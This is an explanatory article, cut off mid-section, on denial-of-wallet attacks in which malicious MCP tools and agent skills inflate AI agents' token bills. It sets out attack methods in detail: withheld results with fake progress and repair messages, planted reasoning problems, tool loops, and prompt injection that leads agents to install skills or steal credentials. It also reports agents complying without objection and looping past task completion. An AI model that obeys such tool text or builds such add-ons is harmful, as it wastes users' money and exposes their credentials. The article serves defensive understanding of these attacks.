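# Malicious AI agent tools and skills that run up token costs

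## How can an add-on for an AI agent run up its user's bill?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, choosing actions and reading their results. Users can extend it with add-ons, many of them written by strangers. Some add-ons are programs that look things up or change files, and others are written instructions for particular jobs. A malicious add-on can make the agent repeat steps, do work the task never needed, or carry more and more text from one step to the next. Model providers charge by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of one, so the user pays for all this while the add-on's author pays next to nothing. Security researchers call this a denial-of-wallet attack, meaning it harms victims by making them pay for computing they did not need. The agent often still gives the right answer, which leaves the user little reason to check how it got there.

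### One run, step by step

When a user asks an agent whether it will rain in Lyon tomorrow, the host, which is the program that runs the agent, assembles a text for the model called the context. The context contains the host's standing instructions, the user's question and a description of each tool the agent may use. The model cannot fetch a forecast itself, so it replies with a tool call, which is a request that the host run a named function with given arguments. In this case, the function looks up a forecast and the argument is the city's name. The host runs the function, adds the text it gets back (the tool return) to the context, and sends the whole context, now longer, to the model again. The model may then make another tool call or write its answer, which ends the run.

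The model retains nothing between these calls, so each call's context has to include whatever the model needs from earlier steps, and the provider charges for that text every time. Some providers store the conversation on their own servers so that the host doesn't have to resend it, but *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier tool returns can still count as billable input in later calls.

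The number of calls is not fixed in advance, either. After each call, the model reads the result and decides whether the task seems to need another step. Unless the host supplies a running total, the model has no information about what the session has cost so far.

### Tool servers and skills

Add-ons come in two main kinds. The first, a tool server, is a program that offers one or more tools to hosts, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. When a host connects, the server sends a list of its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its arguments. The host puts this list into the context, and the model picks from it. The MCP documentation calls tools "model-controlled" because the model can find and invoke them based on its own understanding of the situation.

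A skill is a folder of written instructions. The format's documentation, Agent Skills' *What are skills*, requires only a file named SKILL.md, which holds a name, a short description and directions for some task. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents, but a skill for preparing expense reports might be just two pages of prose. The format calls for the agent to see only each skill's name and description at startup, and to read the full instructions when a task matches. But *Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent host, placed the SKILL.md of every enabled skill in the context on every model call, whether or not the agent used that skill.

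A model follows instructions written by a skill's author because that is how skills are meant to work. A tool's returns are supposed to be data, but the model receives them as prose in one continuous text, along with the user's request and the tool descriptions. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, observes that the protocol does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data, and that the model cannot reliably tell them apart when fetched material contains instructions.

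Having the model disregard all directions in tool returns wouldn't help much either, because many are legitimate. A document service may reply that this is page one of three, or that the date was in the wrong format, and a useful agent responds by fetching page two or correcting the date. A malicious server can exploit the same responsiveness. Hosts can check that a return has the declared structure, but Zhang and colleagues note that a well-formed return can still lead the agent into repeated calls or long-winded output.

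A skill's text is stored in a folder, so anyone can read it before installing the skill. A remote tool server, however, generates its responses when the agent calls it, so its behaviour can change after a reviewer has approved it.

### Why long runs cost more than proportionally

Suppose the first context holds P tokens and every tool return adds T more. The first model call reads P tokens. The second reads P + T, the third P + 2T, and the Nth reads P + (N−1)T. Adding these up gives the cumulative input over N model calls, in the form that Zhang and colleagues use:

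N·P + N(N−1)/2 · T

The first term grows in proportion to the number of calls. The second grows roughly with the square of that number, because the user pays for each tool result again on every later call.

If P is 2,000 tokens and T is 1,000, a run of two model calls (one to request the forecast, one to answer) uses 2 × 2,000 + 1 × 1,000 = 5,000 input tokens. A run of twenty calls uses 20 × 2,000 + 190 × 1,000 = 230,000. At an illustrative price of $5 per million input tokens, the first run costs $0.025 and the second costs $1.15, or 46 times as much for ten times the calls. The two terms are equal at five calls, and in longer runs most of the input cost comes from rereading old tool returns.

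Discounts for cached input reduce this cost. A provider can keep the processed form of text it has recently read and charge less when a later call begins with the same text. In an agent run, each context mostly repeats the previous one, so most of the input can qualify. The table adds a third run, of 200 calls, and a hypothetical 90 percent discount on every repeated token.

| Model calls | Cumulative input tokens | Cost at $5 per million | Cost with repeated input at $0.50 per million |
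|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | $0.025 | $0.016 |
| 20 | 230,000 | $1.15 | $0.21 |
| 200 | 20,300,000 | $101.50 | $11.05 |

The discount cuts the price considerably, but the bill still grows faster than the number of calls. Going from 20 calls to 200 multiplies the discounted bill by about 53. The model reads the same number of tokens in both price columns, so the squared term remains, at a lower price per token. The saving depends on the context beginning with identical text each time, which is why the July specification from Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that servers list their tools in a consistent order.

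That same July revision made each tool call a single self-contained request, so a tool server no longer has to keep a session open between calls (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). Context still accumulates, however, because the host keeps the conversation and feeds it to the model.

The formula is a simplification. It leaves out the tokens the model writes, which providers price separately and which also join the context. It also leaves out the model's maximum context length, and it assumes that the host keeps every return in full, whereas some hosts shorten or summarise old material. The growth it describes also occurs in ordinary tasks, because the agent has to keep earlier results that later steps depend on.

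A malicious add-on can lengthen the returns (raising T), prolong the run (raising N), or get the model to write more. A skill that the host loads on every call also raises P. In the twenty-call example, doubling the length of every return brings cumulative input to 420,000 tokens, while doubling the number of calls brings it to 860,000. A host that limits only the size of each return therefore still lets an add-on increase the number of calls, which has the larger effect.

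### From cloud functions to agents

The idea of attacking someone by running up their bill is older than AI agents. Cohen (2009), in *Cloud Attack*, credited the security blogger Christofer Hoff with the phrase "Economic Denial of Sustainability", for an attack that makes a company's cloud costs too high to bear. Serverless computing then tied cost more closely to use. A developer uploads a function, and the cloud provider runs it whenever a certain event occurs and charges for each run. Amazon launched Lambda, a service of this kind, in 2014. Dorsett, Mann and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures*, say that denial of wallet emerged as a separate class of attack in the mid-2010s.

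One early published use of the name "denial of wallet" is in an October 2018 report on serverless risks by the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that produces security guidance. The report described an attacker who aims to waste an organisation's money rather than stop its service. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) gave the first academic definition of the attack as the deliberate, massive and continual triggering of serverless functions so that inflated usage bills exhaust the victim's finances. The paper contrasts this with the more familiar denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of requests overwhelms a server and keeps legitimate users out. A serverless platform responds to the same flood by running more copies of the function, so the service stays up and its owner gets the bill. An attacker can also send requests slowly, since the attack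 doesn't need to exhaust everything at once, and slow traffic looks like ordinary use.

Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attack in 2021. Four years later, Dorsett and colleagues still found few detailed reports, which they attributed partly to cloud providers and their customers not disclosing attacks.

Zhang and colleagues extend the term to agents that call tools, where the victim pays repeatedly for the model to process text that the attacker controls. The attacks are similar, but an attacker targeting a serverless application sends requests from outside, whereas a malicious add-on works within a run that the user started. The user's own agent makes the costly calls on the user's account, during a task the user asked for, so a filter on incoming traffic from strangers doesn't catch them.

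OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers a wider category of problems, in which applications allow excessive and uncontrolled use of a language model. Its examples include denial of wallet, floods of oversized input and the copying of a model through mass queries. The entry mostly concerns outsiders who overload somebody's application. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top-ten list in August, and the category rose from tenth place to sixth. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, the entry now centres on cost asymmetry, where an attacker spends almost nothing to trigger expensive computation, and chains of MCP tools are among the things that multiply the expense. The new rank reflects practitioners' concern more than the number of attacks, because a community vote carries three-quarters of the weight and recorded incidents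 one-quarter.

ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American research organisation MITRE, has an entry called *Agentic Resource Consumption*. It describes attackers who push an agent into needless queries, many separate tool calls or recursive loops, and lists poisoned tool data as one way to do this.

### Money, quotas and time

Many agents run on a schedule with nobody watching, so inflated runs that cost about a dollar each can add up to a large bill. The twenty-call run from the worked example would cost $828 if repeated every hour for thirty days, compared with $18 for the two-call version. Dong and Lu switched off scheduled runs during their own experiments to keep their bill under control.

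Users on a flat-rate plan with a usage quota lose no money, but the inflated run uses up more of their quota, so the agent may stop before it finishes the task or be unavailable for the next one. A spending limit set by the user has a similar effect once the agent reaches it. OWASP pointed out in 2018 that an attacker who can drive a serverless application's spending up to its budget limit can take the service offline.

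Extra calls also take time. The user waits for twenty model calls where two would have done, and this holds whatever the pricing plan.

A runaway agent can also harm other users. Where several agents share one account, it can trigger the provider's throttling for all of them. FINOS, a financial-industry open-source foundation, lists throttling alongside exhausted token budgets and inflated cost in its threat catalogue entry *Denial of Wallet via token-expensive or unthrottled agentic calls*. An organisation that runs a model on its own hardware does not pay a provider per token, but the inflated run occupies processors that its other users need. Zhang and colleagues cite ThinkTrap, an attack that lowered throughput in a controlled deployment of this kind by eliciting very long outputs.

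### What an amplification factor measures

Researchers usually report the size of an attack as an amplification factor, which is resource use under attack divided by some reference. Studies choose different references and count different tokens, so their factors are not directly comparable. In the worked example, a malicious add-on stretches a task from two model calls to twenty, and the same run gives three different factors. Cumulative input is 46 times that of a baseline run, meaning the same task without the add-on, and 115 times the input of the first call alone. Measured in money, with the cache discount from the table, the factor is about 13.

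Published figures differ in this way. Zhang and colleagues divide a session's cumulative input by the input of its first call, and their highest factor is 14,293. Dong and Lu divide median cumulative input under attack by the median for normal requests to the same model, and get factors between 2.74 and 16.40 for their main attack. The two sets of factors don't show how much worse one attack is than the other, because harmless sessions can also have high factors on the first-call measure. The harmless two-call forecast has a factor of 2.5, and a harmless task that needs twenty calls has a factor of 115.

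## How do malicious skills and tools reach users?

Most malicious add-ons reach users the same way useful ones do. Someone publishes a skill or tool server in a public registry, a user or an agent finds and installs it, and the host starts adding its text to the model's context.

### What a publisher has to provide

ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, the open-source agent host. An author signs in and uploads a skill folder with a name, a version number and catalogue details. Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub confirms that the account may publish under the chosen owner's name, checks the files and metadata, and holds the release as pending while automated security checks run. Nobody can find or install the release until it passes. ClawHub also reserves topic names such as "verified", "official" and "trusted", so publishers can't give those labels to their own skills.

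The only proof of identity these rules list for an ordinary skill is control of an account. New GitHub accounts apparently have to wait before publishing, but unofficial guides differ on how long. The user-written *Skill Publish Guide* on ClawHub gives one week, and ClawKit gives fourteen days. An attacker who plans ahead can easily wait out either delay.

Authors can also publish skills from a GitHub repository. GitHub's manual page *gh-skill-publish* describes a command that checks whether a skill's name follows the format's rules and matches its folder, and whether the skill has the required description. A malicious skill can meet all of these conditions. Another registry, skills.sh, owned by the cloud company Vercel, lists skills stored in GitHub repositories, so an author can change a skill's text after it is listed by editing the repository.

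Tool servers often arrive as ordinary software packages from npm, the main public repository for JavaScript, or PyPI, its Python counterpart. MCP servers also have their own catalogues. The official MCP Registry, which opened in preview in September 2025, holds descriptions that point to packages stored elsewhere. It ties each server's name to a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher controls. This helps establish who published the entry, but not how the server behaves.

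### From listing to first use

Most OpenClaw users find and install skills through ClawHub, according to *From Automation to Infection* (2026), an analysis by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. Installation takes a single command. A user choosing between unfamiliar skills has little to judge them by except names, descriptions, install counts and trending lists, all of which an attacker can influence.

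Agents install skills too, and a skill already in place can affect where they look for others. *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, by the security company Zenity, describes an example from a July 2026 campaign. A document inside a malicious skill directed agents to treat skills.sh as the authoritative source whenever a user supplied a link to it, and not to go to GitHub instead.

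OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, where it can execute commands, change files and make network requests. A malicious skill could affect the whole system unless the user confines OpenClaw to a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates a skill's instructions from the agent's own authority. The skill can therefore act through any account the agent has already logged into. Many legitimate skills also come with set-up steps, such as running a command or downloading another program, so users are used to following them.

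An add-on that only wastes tokens needs far less access. It works as long as the model reads its text and the user's account pays for the calls, so it doesn't have to read a password or contact an outside server. A sandbox may therefore protect the user's files without limiting the bill.

### Four delivery channels

Dong and Lu list four ways a token-draining skill could reach an OpenClaw user. In each, the attacker needs to control only the skill's content or something it depends on, not the model provider.

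- **Public registry.** The attacker publishes the skill on ClawHub and waits for people to install it.
- **Compromised dependency.** The skill's author may be honest, but the skill relies on an outside package or data source that an attacker has taken over. Someone who read the skill before installing it would find nothing wrong.
- **Local access.** Someone who can write to the agent's skills directory puts the skill there directly. An attacker with this much access could usually do worse than run up a bill.
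- **Agent self-generation.** The agent reads text, perhaps on a web page, containing instructions that lead it to write and install a malicious skill itself. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats material it was only supposed to read as a command. Registry checks don't apply, because the skill never passes through a registry.

Dong and Lu ran their experiments on their own accounts, with a skill they had installed themselves, so they did not measure how often each channel would succeed. The campaigns below mostly used registries and package repositories.

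A skill can also change after installation without a new release. The security company ESET (2026) found a skill that its author had designed to rewrite itself and accept changes from outside. After a month, such a skill might be very different from the version the user reviewed.

### What the known campaigns were after

In 2025, someone published a tool server on npm called postmark-mcp, which let agents send mail through Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software. The package worked properly for fifteen versions, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Koi, the security company that discovered the change, called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. Postmark said it had no connection with the package and had not previously published its own MCP server on npm. The attacker could therefore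 use the company's name without competing with a genuine package.

Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week. It guessed that a fifth of these were in active use, and from that estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were copied a day. These figures are unreliable. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, dates the malicious version to 17 September 2025 and puts total downloads at just over 1,643. If that total is right, the package can't have had 1,500 downloads a week for long. One organisation may also download a package many times, and anyone who stayed on an earlier version was unaffected.

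Attackers turned to skills in early 2026, soon after OpenClaw became popular. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, counted 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January, and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. The attackers disguised most of them as cryptocurrency trading tools and persuaded users to run commands that installed an infostealer, a program meant to collect wallet keys, exchange credentials and saved browser passwords.

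VirusTotal analysed about 3,000 OpenClaw skills and attributed 314 malicious ones to a single ClawHub user. One of these posed as a Yahoo Finance tool. Its folder contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it, because the harm lay in written instructions to download and run a program from elsewhere. Other companies published their own counts, and Koi reported 341 malicious skills. These figures shouldn't be added together, because several reports describe the same attackers' server and probably many of the same skills.

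ClawHub responded by screening skills before release. Unit 42 nevertheless found five malicious skills still available between February and May 2026. Three of them delivered infostealers. The other two made money through the agent's ordinary work:

- A skill called money-radar offered advice on banks and brokerages. It had the agent fetch a list of about 60 financial products before answering any question on the subject, and recommend them through links that paid the skill's author a commission. The author could change the list at any time without touching the published skill.
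- A skill called letssendit had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token at the lowest price, before the agents received any, and sell once outside buyers had pushed the price up.

ClawHub removed all five after Unit 42 reported them. SecurityWeek covered a similar scheme, in which a skill called bob-p2p posed as a marketplace for software services. It had agents store their wallet keys unprotected and buy a worthless cryptocurrency token.

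The campaign that Zenity found on skills.sh has the largest install count. On 2 July 2026 an attacker copied the entire GitHub repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a look-alike name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July and were still harmless. On 11 July the attacker added a set-up guide that led agents to fetch and run a remote program. The program searched for more than a hundred kinds of credential files, including cloud keys, database passwords and the settings of AI coding tools.

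The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The harmful command was in a secondary document, which an agent would open only when Paperclip needed installing. The same attacker put two related packages on PyPI. Other researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks after they became malicious. Vercel and GitHub removed them on 2 August, within twelve hours of hearing from Zenity.

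By then the displayed install counts for the whole family came to more than 1.7 million, though Zenity warns that these are not unique users. On 11 July the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and six skills together showed 46,600, so the six counts must have been almost identical. Probably people installed the six skills together and the registry counted each installation six times. On that assumption, 1.7 million installs would mean under 300,000 installations. Some of those took place before 11 July, others may have been repeats or made by automated systems, and even a malicious copy stole nothing until someone ran the attacker's program. Zenity says it does not know the number of victims.

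TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that, besides this campaign, Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, along with hundreds of empty package names that attackers seemed to be holding for later use. A skill can also get many installs without being useful. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a harmless test skill from the security firm AIR reached 26,000 agents, by the firm's own count.

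ESET's threat report, published in July 2026, covers far more skills. Between March and May, the number of skills its systems had scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000. The number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, and the number it considered suspicious rose from about 10,000 to over 25,000. The malicious share fell from about 1 percent to about 0.3 percent, so much of the growth in the number of malicious skills may come from wider scanning.

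ESET counted published skills, so its figures don't measure how many people installed each one. Its malicious category also includes skills for breaking into company networks, which some users presumably install knowingly. Others were built to steal data or download malware.

### Has anyone caught an add-on draining tokens on purpose?

None of these campaigns was reported to be aimed at wasting tokens. As of early December 2026, a brief search found no confirmed case of a published add-on that wasted tokens on purpose. The search covered the incident reports above, one general web query and one news query. It did not cover registries' takedown records, issue trackers or user forums, where complaints about an expensive skill would probably appear first.

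News coverage can give a different impression. For example, Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) has a headline about costs rising 658-fold, but the figure comes from a laboratory study.

The lack of a confirmed case is fairly weak evidence that nobody has tried. Token draining is harder to detect than password theft, which may leave the user with money missing and investigators with a program they can recover. If a skill causes an agent to make twenty calls instead of two, the user still gets a correct answer, and the somewhat larger bill may not show which skill was responsible. Researchers who collect malicious skills also tend to look for malware and stolen data. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills, but even in a collection that large, researchers would find token draining only if they checked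 for it.

Some published skills spend their users' tokens for other people's purposes. Whenever a user asked money-radar a financial question, the agent read a list of products on which the skill's author hoped to earn commission, at the user's expense. ClawSwarm, another skill on ClawHub, connects agents to an outside network and can have them check in for new instructions every thirty minutes. ClawHub's audit page, *ClawSwarm*, warns users not to let the agent follow those instructions automatically. The check-ins use tokens even when there is nothing to do, but the skill is open about joining the network, and the audit does not accuse it of trying to run up bills.

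Large bills also occur without an attacker. Hale (2026) warned in September, in *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, that agents running unchecked may be causing unexpectedly high spending. An agent might keep retrying a step that can't succeed, or a badly written skill might make it reread a long document for every question. The bill could look the same as one from an attack. To show intent, an investigator would need evidence from the add-on itself, such as steps that don't help with the task or instructions to hide the extra work from the user.

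### Who gains from another person's bill?

The money a victim loses to a token drain goes to the model provider, and the attacker normally gets none of it. Dong and Lu assume a publisher who wants to raise the victim's costs and slow their system, which leaves open what the publisher would gain. A business might want a competitor's service to become slow or expensive. An extortionist could demand payment to stop, and someone with a grudge might be satisfied with the damage. A company that resells access to models, or charges for each use of its tool, would profit directly from extra calls. All of these motives are plausible, but none of the campaigns above provides an example.

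Stealing credentials has a more obvious payoff. An API key is a code that lets software use a paid service on someone's account, and a thief can use it for their own work or sell it. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) describes how attackers stole a key in March 2026 from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They used $600,000 worth of model credits, and nobody noticed for weeks. METR was not paying for the tokens, and Woollacott does not link the theft to an add-on.

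In the worked example from the previous section, stretching a task from two model calls to twenty wasted about $1.13. An attacker would need more than 530,000 such runs to waste $600,000, and would gain nothing from them. An attacker with a stolen key, by contrast, can choose what the computing is used for. In October, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reported on attackers who had built an agent to take over exposed AI models and use them to steal more credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

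An attacker who persuades a user to install a malicious skill can often attempt either theft or token draining, and theft is the better choice for most criminals. Token draining makes more sense when theft is difficult, for instance because the agent runs in a sandbox with no valuable credentials, or when the attacker mainly wants to cause harm.

A skill could also combine the two by having the victim's agent do useful work for the attacker. ESET raises this possibility about a skill that evaluates videos using the user's key for Google's Gemini models. ESET blocked the skill as malicious, noting that its developers could change the instructions to send themselves the key or run their own tasks at the user's expense. ESET did not report that they had done either.

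## How can one tool keep an agent calling it?

A tool can keep an agent calling it by holding back the result the agent needs. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built tool servers that can return a correct result immediately but release it only after the agent has made several long calls. Until then, the server replies that the job is still in progress or that the last call needs repair. The 658-fold increase in the Tech Times headline comes from this January study.

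### How the exchange works

A malicious version of the forecast tool from the first section has the same function name as an honest one and eventually returns the same forecast. The attacker changes only the text around them, meaning the tool's description and its status and error messages. A run then goes as follows:

1. The user asks about the weather and the agent calls the tool, as it would have done anyway. The attacker doesn't alter the user's question or influence this first choice.
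2. The tool's description asks for a long piece of text with every call. The model has to write that text itself, so it counts as output, which providers usually price higher than input.
3. The server replies that the job is in progress and asks for another call. If the model has cut the text short, the server asks it to repair the call, and the failed attempt doesn't count towards finishing.
4. After a set number of accepted calls, the server returns the forecast and the agent answers the user.

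The agent complies because these messages resemble the legitimate instructions in tool outputs that a useful agent has to follow. They also come from the tool it is using for the task, and it has no other way to get the forecast. When Zhou and colleagues asked the models to check their own behaviour for anything suspicious, the models almost never objected. The researchers attribute this to the long calls looking like a required part of the tool's procedure.

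The answer stays correct because the server's last reply contains what a normal server would have sent in its first reply. A user who checks the forecast will find no errors, and the waste shows up only in the call log and the token count.

### Why several calls can waste more than one

Earlier attacks mostly tried to make a single response longer. Each model call can output at most M tokens, which limits how much such an attack can add. An attack that causes n calls can produce up to nM tokens.

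*An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the limit on response length matters. The paper tests an attack called Engorgio on 13 open models. A model normally ends its response by producing an end marker, and Engorgio searches for prompts that make this marker unlikely. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the attack raised one model's average response length from 232 tokens to 944, or about 4 times. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it raised the same model's average from 314 to 3,952, or about 13 times. The average came close to the limit in both cases, so most of the difference came from the higher limit. Engorgio's main version requires access to the model's internal parameters, which an add-on's developer usually won't have.

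In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) attacked models through material that an application fetches, such as a web page. The attacker plants an unrelated problem in the page, and the model works through it in its reasoning before answering the user's question. Reasoning is text that a model writes before its answer, and users often can't see it. On one set of questions, OpenAI's o1 went from about 160 reasoning tokens to 7,440, a 46-fold increase, and still answered every question correctly. The loss is small even so, since 7,440 tokens cost about 19 cents at an illustrative $25 per million output tokens.

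Earlier attacks made agents repeat their actions, but the agents often failed their tasks as a result. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to trap agents in loops until they ran out of permitted steps. In a simulator with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share of failed tasks rose from 15.3 to 59.4 percent. A user is likely to notice an agent that keeps failing. The attack was also much weaker when it came from outside material instead of the user's own instructions. Its success rate fell from 90 to 20 percent on an email agent, where the outside material was a received email, and from 85 percent to zero on an agent that analysed data files.

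Zhou and colleagues' attack makes the agent call the tool repeatedly and still lets it finish the task. The ceiling of nM tokens can't rise indefinitely, because everything the model writes is added to the context, which has a maximum length. In their experiments, M was 16,384 tokens and the context could hold 131,072, so if the host keeps everything, there is room for at most eight full-length outputs.

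### What the experiments measured

The researchers tested six models with public weights, all released in 2024 or 2025. The tasks were 261 queries from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, two benchmarks for tool use. Each query needed only one tool and one user request. The researchers dropped queries that a test model often answered without calling the tool. They ran the rest in a modified agent simulator that replaced real tools with stubs, which return fixed placeholder data without contacting any outside service.

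The table shows average output tokens per query, first with the honest server and then with the malicious one.

| Model | ToolBench | Factor | BFCL | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 → 81,830 | 315 | 195 → 77,052 | 395 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 → 65,273 | 102 | 770 → 67,585 | 88 |
| GLM | 634 → 63,694 | 100 | 389 → 67,656 | 174 |
| Mistral Large | 127 → 61,354 | 483 | 87 → 57,255 | 658 |
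| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 → 65,546 | 333 | 157 → 68,464 | 436 |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 → 85,037 | 66 | 950 → 90,298 | 95 |

The amplification factors range from about 66 to 658, mostly because some models answer much more briefly than others in ordinary runs. Those runs differ in length by a factor of 15, while the longest attacked average is only 1.6 times the shortest. The factor of 658 belongs to the shortest attacked run in the table, and the longest attacked run has a factor of 95.

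These lengths also fit the nM limit. The attack had a budget of six tool calls, which could produce at most 98,304 output tokens in total. Every average output length under the attack was well above the 16,384 tokens that one call allows, and the highest was 92 percent of the six-call maximum. When Zhou and colleagues ran OverThink on the same tasks, it never averaged more than 13,053 tokens.

Repeating OverThink's planted problems over six tool calls with an honest server used at most 15,426 tokens on average, so extra calls alone weren't enough. The malicious server produced far more output because it also made each call long. Caps on tokens or tool calls limited the waste but did not reliably stop the attack.

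The final answers were usually still correct. Depending on the model and benchmark, agents completed 84 to 100 percent of tasks with the honest server and 76 to 96 percent under attack. The average drop was nine percentage points. The largest was 19 points, for Llama-DeepSeek-70B on BFCL, a drop that someone who used that agent every day might well notice.

Zhou and colleagues compared hand-written malicious text with a version that a program had optimised. The hand-written version averaged between 32,853 and 71,032 output tokens, or 40 to 436 times the ordinary amount, but its success rate was as low as 50 percent. On ToolBench with Qwen-3-32B, optimisation raised the success rate from 51.3 to 80.5 percent and the output from 37,425 to 65,273 tokens. An attacker could get much of the effect without optimisation, but the agent would fail more often and give the user more reason to investigate.

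### The effect on shared hardware

Longer runs also use more electricity and memory, which matters most to organisations that run models on their own machines. Energy use rose roughly 100 to 560 times, with the largest increase, from 5.63 watt-hours to 3,159, in Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench.

While a model is writing, the graphics processors keep a processed copy of the context in memory, called the key-value cache. At their peak, runs typically filled less than 1 percent of the memory set aside for this cache in ordinary use and between 35 and 74 percent under attack. Attacks therefore leave less room for other users' requests. A harmless task running on the same machine as an attack lost about half its throughput on average, and between 35 and 66 percent in individual cases. The single-call OverThink attack mostly had little effect on throughput because it finished quickly.

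### How much of the factor would survive on a real bill?

Zhou and colleagues count only output tokens because, they say, output usually accounts for most of the fees and computing load. This is reasonable for short tasks with little context, but input can matter more in longer agent runs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight models on 500 programming problems and found that input drove the cost even with cache discounts.

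Counting input tokens changes the 658-fold result considerably. The table below prices that case at $25 per million output tokens and $5 per million input tokens, with no cache discount. It assumes two model calls in the ordinary run and seven in the attacked run, six to call the tool and one to answer. It also assumes that the host keeps all the text the model wrote in the attacked run, and it ignores the short tool returns.

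| Tokens counted | Ordinary run | Attacked run | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | $0.002 | $1.43 | 658 |
| Output and input, context starting at 2,000 tokens | $0.022 | $2.50 | 113 |
| Output and input, context starting at 20,000 tokens | $0.20 | $3.13 | 15 |

The victim loses more money in each successive row, even though the factor falls from 658 to 15. Counting input tokens raises the attacked bill because the model rereads its own long calls. But it raises the ordinary bill by a far larger proportion, because that bill was almost nothing when only 87 output tokens counted. An agent with lengthy standing instructions and many tools could easily start with 20,000 input tokens, so a factor in the tens is more realistic for it than one in the hundreds.

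Ordinary work can also be much larger than these benchmark queries. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per programming task than GPT-5. The attacked run in the table's middle row uses about 270,000 tokens in total, which would add less than a fifth to a 1.5-million-token task. Such an increase would be hard to spot, because the largest of four runs on the same problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the smallest.

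A long task could also make the damage worse. In the benchmark queries, the agent had nothing left to do once the tool returned its result. In a longer session, the 57,255 tokens the model wrote would remain in the context unless the host removed them. If thirty more model calls followed, processing that text again each time would add about 1.7 million input tokens. Zhou and colleagues' results don't cover this case.

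Tests on working agents have produced smaller factors. Kumar and colleagues put their planted problems into skill files for three coding agents. Reasoning tokens rose 2.8 times in Claude Code, 4.3 times in Codex and 12.7 times in OpenCode, and the agents' programs still passed every test. *Clawdrain* reports the factors of up to 16.40 given earlier for a version of the progress-and-repair pattern written as an OpenClaw skill. These studies count different tokens from Zhou and colleagues, and some of the gap comes from larger baselines, so the smaller factors don't show that deployed agents resist the attack.

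The single-tool tasks may also have made the attack easier. A deployed agent often has another way to get the same information, such as a web search, and might switch to it after a few unhelpful replies. The developer can also compare the suspicious tool with a real weather service, whereas a stub doesn't show how long a legitimate call should take. The experiments don't show how often agents would stop using a malicious tool if they had an alternative.

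The figures also apply only to requests in which the agent calls the malicious tool. *Beyond Max Tokens* does not cover how an attacker gets a user to install the server or gets the agent to choose it. *From Shield to Target* (2026), a paper on attacks against agents' safety filters, points out that controlling one of an agent's tools is a much stronger capability than planting text in a page the agent reads. Open registries make it easy to publish a tool, but an attacker still needs somebody to install it. If the agent then uses the tool for one request in fifty, the only extra cost on the other forty-nine is for the tokens in the tool's description.

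### Do newer models still keep calling?

The six models are old by the standards of late 2026, but a November study suggests that more capable ones can also get stuck. In *OverServe*, Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool that truthfully reports whether a background process, such as updating a staff directory, has finished. The process stayed pending while other updates kept arriving, and the agents kept checking even though they had already done the job the user wanted.

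In one comparison with a limit of 40 model turns, Claude Sonnet 5 made more than nine times as many tool calls as in ordinary runs on both tasks. Across five sets of business tasks with various limits, the average increase was about 4 times for Sonnet 5 and about 10 times for all four models. The original tasks still passed their checks. These agents had several tools and multi-step jobs, so repeated calling also happens outside one-tool benchmarks.

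In *OverServe*, however, the victim is the provider of an online business service, who pays for the agent's tokens. The attacker is a customer who supplies both the tool and a request asking the agent to confirm that the process has finished. The tool had no effect without that request. In a test with Qwen3.8-27B, the agent made four tool calls and never used the added tool when it received only the original task. When the request was included, it made 40 calls, 36 of them to the added tool.

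An attacker who publishes a tool server normally can't write the user's request, so Zhou and colleagues' design withholds something the user has already asked for. This gives the agent a reason to keep calling the tool.

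## How do several tools together form a loop?

Several tools can keep an agent busy even if none of them withholds a result. Each returns something relevant and recommends a plausible next step, and the last recommendation leads back to the first tool. Suppose an agent preparing an expense report has three tools from the same server:

list receipts → check totals → update categories → list receipts

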